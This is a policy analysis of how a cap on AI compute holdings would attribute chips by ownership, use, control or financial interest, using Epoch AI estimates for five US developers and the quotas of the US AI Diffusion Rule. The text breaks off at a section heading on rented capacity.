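# How a cap on total AI compute would count rented capacity, affiliates and investors

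## What a cap on compute holdings would have to count

AI compute is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Governments that want to influence AI development often look to these chips first, because chips are easier to find and count than software or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that nobody can buy or run enough chips for advanced training without attracting notice, and that a government can withhold a physical object far more easily than an algorithm.

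A holdings cap would limit the total computing capacity that one actor may hold at a time, whatever the actor does with it. To apply one, a regulator needs an attribution rule, which determines which actor each chip counts against. Attribution can be difficult because one firm may own a chip while another operates the building, a third rents the capacity and a fourth has paid for it in return for shares. Depending on the rule, the same cap could restrict a firm tightly or hardly at all.

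### Capacity and training compute

"Compute" can mean capacity, which is the number of operations (simple arithmetic steps) that chips can perform per second, or training compute, which is the total number of operations used to make one model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, capacity would be the car's top speed.

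Time links the two, along with utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a version of this formula to convert operations into dollars. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million chip-hours. That is 39 days on 100,000 H100s, or about four days on a million. At the paper's assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million to $280 million.

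Chips differ in speed, so a cap cannot simply count them. One common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, using the bit length that gives the highest result. An H100's TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The 8-bit figure is the same because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A TPUv7 at 2.3 times the H100's speed has a TPP of about 36,400, and a million of them total about 36.4 billion.

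The choice of unit can change the count substantially. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, compared with the usual two times. Relative to chips with the usual ratio, a Rubin chip would count 2.2 times as much under a cap based on 8-bit speeds as under one based on 16-bit speeds. Peak speeds also leave out memory and networking. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for the H800 than for the H100, which has the same peak speed, because the H800's memory and connections are slower.

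### Limits on a run and limits on a holder

Existing AI laws mostly set a per-run threshold, a limit or duty that applies once training one model takes more than a set number of operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Which operations should count is unsettled. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. The EU act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

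A million H100s running at 30% utilisation would give a developer more than 9 × 10^27 operations a year. The developer could spend all of that on experiments, customer service and dozens of models that each stay just under 10^26 operations, and a per-run threshold of 10^26 would not apply. A holdings cap would count all million chips as soon as the developer held them.

The main reason to cap compute holdings is that much of the progress in AI now comes from software. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the number of operations spent on training it multiplied by "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and architecture that make each operation count for more. Researchers need chips to test ideas for these improvements. AI agents now do part of this research, and each running copy of an agent needs chips too. A limit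 on individual training runs would not restrict the chips used for tests or agents.

Recent evidence suggests that this matters. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By Cotra's account, METR found that capabilities at the company advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the causal claim.

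METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once this extra compute is counted, AI's own share falls below half. This strengthens the case for limiting chips, and Tadepalli takes it as a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.

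### Where the compute goes

Spending figures show how little of a developer's compute a per-run threshold covers. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, the ones that produce released models, with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute:

| Developer | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
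| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

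Besides R&D, AI companies use compute for inference, the running of finished models. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40. If Anthropic divided its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, final training runs took only about 6% of the combined total.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and argued that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training,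 according to backslashN, which cites a clarification by Anthropic. Nesov thinks the company's largest models probably exceeded 10^26 operations.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At Denain and Wu's prices, that quarter's spending would pay for between 35 and 70 training runs of 10^26 operations.

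Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule at 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that regulators should look beyond the size of single runs to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more models but would still not count the experiments behind them.

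Other proposals target research compute directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload it runs and then shrink the share of compute used for capabilities research, from 66% to 20% in its illustration. This addresses a weakness of a plain holdings cap, which would let a developer at its cap expand research by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments. On the 2025 figures, Anthropic could have raised its R&D compute by about two thirds this way, though it would have given up its revenue from customers. Dean and Larsen's scheme also needs an attribution rule to determine which compute belongs in a company's log.

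### How far a cap would slow algorithms

A cap on chips would restrain algorithmic progress only in part, because progress also depends on the work of researchers, human or AI. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, halving R&D compute slows software progress by about 27%. If a cap froze compute while AI multiplied research labour by ten, software progress would still be about 3.5 times as fast as before. A regulator would have to cut R&D compute to about 6% of its earlier level to cancel out that much extra labour.

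These results depend heavily on the form of the equation, which lets labour replace compute without limit. If researchers run out of ways to test ideas with little compute, extra labour adds little and a cap constrains them more. Some algorithms also help only in large training runs, so a developer short of chips would gain less from them. Davidson (2026) examines this pattern in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and expects it to slow a self-reinforcing burst of software progress only slightly, given how companies probably measure their gains.

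A holdings cap would also limit AI labour, since AI researchers run on chips, but software improvements weaken that limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that agentic inference capacity, roughly how much work by AI agents the available chips can support, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute capacity therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A cap fixed in H100e would allow more AI labour every year unless the regulator kept lowering it.

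Training with less compute creates another difficulty. According to backslashN, Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. By the formula above, about 10,700 H100s can deliver 10^26 operations in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had access to around 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. A cap close to the size of today's largest fleets therefore could not stop anyone from training a model with 10^26 operations, but it could slow the leading developers by limiting how many experiments and model copies they run at once.

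### Four ways to assign one chip

Suppose 100,000 H100 chips legally belong to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up solely to own and finance them. A cloud company operates the chips and appoints the SPV's manager. An AI developer rents all the chips for five years and chooses what runs on them. An investor financed the purchase and holds 30% of the developer's shares.

| Attribution rule | Chips count against | In this example |
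|---|---|---|
| Ownership test | whoever holds legal title to them | the SPV |
| Use test | whoever has the right to run workloads on them | the developer |
| Control test | whoever can direct the entity that owns or uses them, or decide how they are used | the cloud company, through the SPV; also the developer, through its lease |
| Financial-interest test | whoever holds more than a set share of the equity or returns of the entity that owns or uses them | the investor, if the set share is below 30% |

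The ownership test is probably the easiest to administer, because invoices and loan documents record who owns the chips. But a developer can easily evade it by renting chips from a special-purpose vehicle that owns nothing else, then renting its next 100,000 from a second one, whose count starts at zero. The test would barely constrain OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their capacity.

The use test applies the cap directly to the developer using the chips, but the regulator has to see rental contracts, which can change much faster than ownership. The regulator also needs a rule for chips that a cloud company keeps idle or rents out by the hour. Unless it counts affiliates (companies under common control) together, a developer can stay under the cap by splitting one lease among several subsidiaries.

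The control test is difficult to apply because two actors can meet it at once. The cloud company directs the owner of the chips and the developer decides what runs on them, so the regulator must choose one actor or count the chips against both. Counting them twice is not necessarily a mistake, because a cap applies to each actor separately and the holdings of all actors need not add up to the world's stock of chips.

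Under the financial-interest test, the investor in the example, with its 30% stake, would count if the legislator set the threshold at 25% but not at 50%. The legislator must also decide whether that stake brings in all 100,000 chips or only 30,000. Counting all of them could push an investor over its cap because of chips it has no power to direct. Such a rule would make it harder for developers to raise money.

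As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to cap the total compute that a company may hold. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second but did not cap them. Evidence on how attribution rules work in practice therefore has to come from other areas, such as export controls, sanctions law, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on commodity positions and radio spectrum. Proposals are also useful, including a draft treaty that would limit clusters of chips regardless of who owns them.

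## Ownership and use of AI chips at five US developers

AI companies rarely disclose how many chips they own or rent, so any analysis of what an attribution rule would do has to rely on estimates. The most detailed public estimates come from two Epoch AI datasets. In April, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented estimates of who owns the chips, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with estimates of who uses them.

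The September dataset covers the five American developers with the most compute. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies that rent nearly all their capacity. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI labs of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. "Use" here means the capacity available to a developer, including capacity that is sometimes idle. This is close to what a use test would count.

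Estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e:

| Company (AI lab) | Owned | Owned and running | Used by the AI lab | 90% range for lab use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 4.98 | 3.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | almost none | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
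| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The central figures are medians. To get the ranges, Epoch AI runs its model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and drops the lowest and highest 5% of results.

### Estimating who owns the chips

The ownership estimates start with the published revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (Google's partner for making TPUs). Dividing it by average chip prices gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then divides Nvidia's chips among its customers. Nvidia has disclosed that large cloud companies account for roughly half of its data-center revenue. Analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending suggest individual shares for 2025 of about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, and 9% each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI raises these buyers' chip counts by 3% to 6% because they pay less per chip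 than smaller customers. It counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's.

By this method, Google owned the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in Nvidia chips and 3.7 million in TPUs at the end of 2025. The estimated range is 4.25 to 5.85 million for Google's total and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta's.

Epoch AI assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", according to its *FAQ*, because it wants to show which companies control the chips. For example, it counts the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center for SpaceX, although outside investors own part of it. The stricter test that a law would use would have to divide such a site among its owners or assign it to a special-purpose vehicle, and SpaceX's count would fall.

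### Estimating who uses them

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from this figure, which most likely measures the peak power draw of servers and networking, without cooling. Small corrections bring it to about 1.95 gigawatts.

Epoch AI then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. The mix matters because newer chips provide much more computing power per megawatt. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt supports about 690 H100e. With Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's fleet averages roughly 890 H100e per megawatt, for a total of 1.74 million H100e.

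Estimating OpenAI's compute from its spending gives nearly the same result as estimating it from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, and at typical rental prices its rate of spending at the end of the year would pay for 1.64 million H100e. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts in its model. About half of that power probably goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver fewer operations per watt than the rest of the fleet.

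Anthropic seems likely to have had more than one million H100e at the end of 2025, although its spending suggests a lower figure. Its reported cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's fleet would be only about 0.7 million H100e. But Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at two Amazon campuses alone by the end of the year, and it also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. The bill could be consistent with a larger fleet because Trainium chips are relatively cheap and Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year.

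For a lab inside a larger company, the hard part is working out how much of the parent's fleet it gets. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models. Epoch AI therefore credits the lab with about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the half that Google keeps for itself:

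3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork, as Epoch AI admits. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with an even split between cloud and internal use, because training and running Gemini for consumers would together leave almost nothing for Google's other internal AI.

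Meta gives no breakdown either. The model assigns Meta's lab about 52% of the running fleet (range 33% to 81%) and adds a small amount of rented capacity. SpaceXAI is much easier to measure, because nearly all its chips were in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has disclosed most of the chip counts. Even so, Epoch AI's figure for SpaceXAI has changed from 615,000 H100e in the launch announcement to 635,000 in the current documentation.

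### Applying a cap of 1.5 million H100e

The table below shows how a cap of 1.5 million H100e per company would have applied at the end of 2025, using median estimates in millions of H100e. The column for whole companies includes chips that a parent uses for search or advertising but leaves out chips that serve its cloud customers. For Google, leaving out the cloud chips subtracts about 1.1 million H100e from its running fleet. In the last column, every chip that a company owns or uses counts toward its cap.

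| Company | Ownership test | Use test, AI lab only | Use test, whole company | Owner and user both charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 (over) | 1.58 (over) | 2.3 (over) | 4.98 (over) |
| Meta | 2.31 (over) | 1.00 | 1.8 (over) | 2.4 (over) |
| OpenAI | about 0 | 1.74 (over) | 1.74 (over) | 1.74 (over) |
| Anthropic | about 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

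Under the ownership test, Google and Meta exceed the cap but OpenAI, which probably used more compute than any other lab, does not. The test could still affect OpenAI indirectly, by limiting the companies it rents from. The five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The world total was about 20 million H100e, so subtracting Google's and Meta's shares leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales alone comes to about 2.7 million, so Microsoft would have been well over the cap. OpenAI could still spread its leases over smaller cloud companies.

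If the regulator applies the use test only to AI labs, OpenAI moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top and Meta drops below the cap. If it applies the test to whole companies, Meta exceeds the cap again, because its other AI systems use about 0.8 million H100e.

Counting each chip toward both its owner and its user catches the same three companies as the use test for whole companies, but OpenAI now ranks third, well behind Google. This method counts nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2.9 million H100e twice, once for the developer and once for the cloud company that owns the chips. If every owner and user in the world had an account, double-counting these two developers' chips alone would bring the total across accounts to about 23 million H100e, although only about 20 million exist. Some chips might count three times, because Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies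 such as CoreWeave and rents some of it out to its own customers.

Counting rented chips twice would also make renting less attractive than buying. A chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon would count against both companies' caps, but if Anthropic bought the same chip, it would count only against Anthropic's.

Anthropic has already started to buy chips. Broadcom has reported $21 billion of TPU orders from Anthropic and plans to deliver one gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, which would nearly fill the cap under the ownership test. It is less clear who will hold legal title to the chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on the deployment and closed a first $35 billion of financing in June.

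### Models that run on a partner's cloud

Customers can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly or through a cloud company. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, the model runs on Microsoft's chips, and OpenAI cannot switch those chips to research. Whether those chips should count as OpenAI's is debatable.

Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for partner-hosted models in opposite ways. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so its figure of 1.19 million H100e probably includes the partners' chips. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to host its models and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue, so its figure of 1.74 million H100e probably excludes those chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of this revenue.

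The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. At that upper estimate, counting them would bring OpenAI's total to about 2.2 million H100e, and OpenAI would exceed a cap of 2 million only if the regulator included them.

Epoch AI estimates how much of Anthropic's compute was partner-hosted in 2025 from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners as their share of that year's revenue. If the partners receive 20% to 40% of each sale, partner-hosted sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, so partner-hosted inference used only about 10% of its total compute. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, made in May, was roughly 25%.

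Under a strict use test, these chips would probably count against the cloud company, which decides what they run. But serving customers this way frees up a developer's other chips. If OpenAI moved more of its customers to Azure, it could use the freed capacity for research without raising its total under the cap. Counting partner-hosted inference against the developer would prevent this, but the developer's total would then include capacity that it cannot redirect and that grows with the partner's sales.

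### Chips that are not yet running

Chips take time to reach a data center and begin running. Companies like Nvidia record a sale when they deliver to the immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers, and the servers then have to be installed. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Technical problems can lengthen the delay. Many early GB200 systems were reportedly delayed for months in 2025 because their racks overheated.

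Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. On that assumption, about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025. The remaining 1.56 million H100e would alone have put Google over a cap of 1.5 million. Worldwide, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running if the typical lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

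A cap that counted chips only once they were running would let a company stockpile them and switch them on quickly if the rules changed. Counting chips from delivery prevents this and is easier to check against invoices, but it also counts chips that a company does not yet have the electricity to run. A regulator would have to decide who holds a chip while it is with a server assembler. Epoch AI assigns such chips to the final customer in its ownership figures.

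### Advertising systems and rentals to rivals

Much of Meta's compute runs the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that these systems used 50% to 60% of its chips. Meta said early that year that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending covers more than AI, so it does not show how Meta divides its chips.

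Leaving these chips out of a cap would fit the aim of slowing frontier AI research, but a regulator would have to know what they are used for. Meta could also reassign many of them to that research, because its recommenders are large transformers, like the models behind chatbots, and run on similar hardware. Epoch AI says it has no firm definition of "frontier AI" use and cannot tell how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary products. A cap on all the chips a company holds would avoid this problem, but it would leave Meta with less room for AI research than OpenAI unless Meta gave up some of its advertising systems.

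Rentals between competitors pose a different problem for counting compute under a cap. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Memphis data centers by mid-2026. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, starting in October, to rent about as much capacity as Colossus 1 has.

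Under the ownership test, these deals would not change the totals. SpaceX would remain just below the cap until it installed more chips, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. Under the use test, the Colossus 1 lease would lower SpaceXAI's total to about 1.1 million H100e, and the Google lease would lower it to about 0.8 million, before any new chips. SpaceX could keep building as long as it found tenants with room under their own caps.

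Public records do not yet track changes in who uses a data center well. Epoch AI's list of large data centers gives an owner and a user for most sites, but it shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 as far back as September 2024, when xAI was running it. For sites that OpenAI and Microsoft share, such as Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, the list does not show how much each company uses. To apply a use test, a regulator would need the dates of each lease and the amount of capacity it covers.

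### How large the errors are

The 90% range for compute use includes the cap of 1.5 million H100e at every lab except SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind's range is 1.54 million H100e wide, which is more than the cap, and the ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's lab have widths between 58% and 69% of the cap. Ownership is less uncertain relative to the cap. Google's and Meta's entire ranges are above it, and SpaceX's fleet is far below it.

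Corrections to the data have also been large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records that in April Epoch removed about 1 million H100e that it had counted twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its chip estimates records that in March Epoch lowered its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon. The difference is roughly 0.7 million H100e, almost half the cap. Satellite images and permits help to check such figures, but as of September 2026 the data center tracker described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

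A regulator with the power to demand chip inventories and rental contracts could resolve much more of the uncertainty than outside researchers can. It could probably settle most of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, where the unknowns are facts such as how many chips they rent. DeepMind would be harder, because part of the uncertainty is about which of Google's activities belong to the lab. Applying the cap to Google as a whole would remove the need to decide that.

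The count would still go out of date quickly. Anthropic was below 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025 by the median estimate, but four data centers that Epoch AI lists under its name were due to reach about 1.8 million by September 2026. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow from the bottom of its estimated range to the top in five months, so even an exact annual count by the regulator would soon be less accurate than today's estimates.

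## Company and country limits under the US AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule is the closest any government has come to setting numerical limits on the compute that particular countries and companies may hold. Its formal text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set quotas in TPP and specified whose chips counted toward each one.

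The rule governed exports, so it did not limit how many chips a company could hold inside the United States. US export law also covers foreign-made chips whose design or manufacture depends on certain American technology, so the rule applied to chips made abroad such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

### Three groups of countries

BIS required a license to ship advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement for some destinations. The most favored group was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could import chips without a license or quota. BIS would refuse almost every application to ship chips to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

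All other countries fell into a middle group, and the quotas applied mainly to them. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 countries in this group. It included India, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland.

### The country allocation

Each middle-group country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 gives:

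790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100e

Under the rule's text (BIS, 2025), BIS would generally approve license applications until a country had used up its allocation, and then deny them. A government could double its allocation, to about 99,700 H100e, by giving the United States certain assurances.

For the country limit, BIS would add up the TPP of all the chips it licensed for a country from 2025 onward, whoever received them. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, although the rule's term for the allocation was "permitted cumulative installed base". A country that already had large data centers therefore got the same allocation for new chips as a country that had none.

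By current data center standards, 49,900 H100e is small. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, those chips would draw only 40 to 70 megawatts. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia alone. They calculated that a single cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation with one cluster of about 13,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

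### Small orders

A separate exception let any recipient outside the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 1,698 H100s

The allowance renewed each January, so one recipient could build up about 5,100 H100e by the end of 2027. These chips did not count toward the country allocation.

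BIS wrote the exception to prevent buyers from getting around the limit by splitting orders. It defined the recipient as the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips in the end, and counted shipments from all sellers and through all middlemen together. A conglomerate with 20 subsidiaries in Brazil would have had one allowance of 1,698 H100s and could not have gained another by opening a subsidiary in Chile.

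If another company was going to operate the chips, one clause let an owner headquartered in an allied country count them toward the operator's allowance instead of its own. An American company could thus have placed 1,698 H100s with a Brazilian operator and another 1,698 with a Kenyan one without using any of its own allowance for the year.

### Authorizations for companies

Companies that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS offered data center owners a national and a universal version. Both required strict physical, personnel and cyber security, and regular chip inventories. Companies with either version no longer drew on the host country's allocation.

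A national authorization covered one company in one country, with a ceiling that rose on a fixed schedule from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. It was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries. Each additional country required a separate authorization with its own ceiling, and the rule did not cap a company's worldwide total. A company with authorizations in four countries could therefore have held almost 1.3 million H100e by 2027.

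The universal authorization was open only to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an allied country. Its limits were percentages of a holder's total AI computing power, not fixed amounts. A holder could put at most 25% outside the allied countries and at most 7% in any one non-allied country. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States.

| Route | Limit | H100e | Counted against |
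|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,698 | the recipient's ultimate parent |
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | the host country |
| Country allocation with assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,700 | the host country |
| National authorization, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP per country | 99,900 | the authorized company |
| National authorization, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion TPP per country | 269,700 | the authorized company |
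| National authorization, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP per country | 319,700 | the authorized company |
| Universal authorization | 7% of the fleet per country, 25% outside allied countries | no fixed number | the authorized company's whole corporate group |

Patel and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of a company's "controlled compute". The rule's text is narrower and counts chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". Chips that a company rented from others counted toward neither the total nor the share abroad.

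With a universal authorization, Google could have placed about 350,000 of its estimated 4.98 million H100e in a single middle-group country, which is seven times that country's allocation. A cloud company that owned 100,000 H100e could have placed 7,000. As renters, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had almost no allowance of their own, but they could have used part of Google's 350,000.

The percentages restricted where a company put its chips, and a company could always raise its allowance elsewhere by buying more chips for use at home. At the 25% limit, it had to add three H100e in allied countries for every one it added elsewhere. A holdings cap modeled on this rule would not limit a company's total compute.

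### Headquarters and ultimate parents

The rule considered where the recipient and its ultimate parent were headquartered, as well as where the chips were going. An unfavorable headquarters location for either company could override a favorable destination. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in an allied country and ordered as many chips as it wanted.

Patel and colleagues illustrate this with Volvo Cars. Volvo has its headquarters in Sweden, one of the 18 allies, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns about 79% of it, according to Caixin Global's *Volvo Cars Gets Permit to Sell Connected Vehicles in US* (2026). Volvo could not have used the exceptions for allied countries or small orders. If it had applied for a license to import H100s to Sweden, BIS would have started from a presumption of denial, as it would for a company in Beijing.

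Volvo is an easy case because Geely owns a large majority of it. The provisions that mention an "ultimate parent" set no ownership threshold for being one, unlike the sanctions rules that use 50%. A company whose largest shareholder was a Chinese investor with 30% would have had to judge for itself whether it had a Chinese parent. For smaller stakes, the rule mostly relied on disclosure. Authorized companies had to report investments and loans from embargoed countries, except very small stakes in companies listed on an allied country's stock exchange.

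The headquarters test was older than the quotas. BIS had introduced it in November 2023 to decide which chip exports needed a license, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts. The Diffusion Rule was the first to combine it with limits on quantity. These combinations show how place and parent worked together:

| Recipient and location | Ultimate parent | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
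| Japanese company in Japan | allied | no license, no quota |
| Volvo Cars in Sweden | embargoed | presumption of denial |
| Indian company in India | middle group | small orders, India's allocation or a national authorization |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | allied | universal authorization, or the same routes as a local company |
| Indian company in France | middle group | license needed above the small-order limit; unclear whether a quota applied |

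The last row, an Indian company's data center in France, exposes a gap in the drafting. The policy on quotas covered shipments to companies with headquarters in a middle-group country, which suggests that India's allocation applied. But BIS planned to count chips by destination, and France had no allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also refers to charging chips to the "host country". On that reading, the data center's chips would not have counted against any allocation. Patel and colleagues read the rule more strictly and thought such a company would need a national authorization to install chips in large numbers. Any cap that uses two attribution tests needs a rule for cases where they assign the same chips to different accounts.

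### Rented capacity

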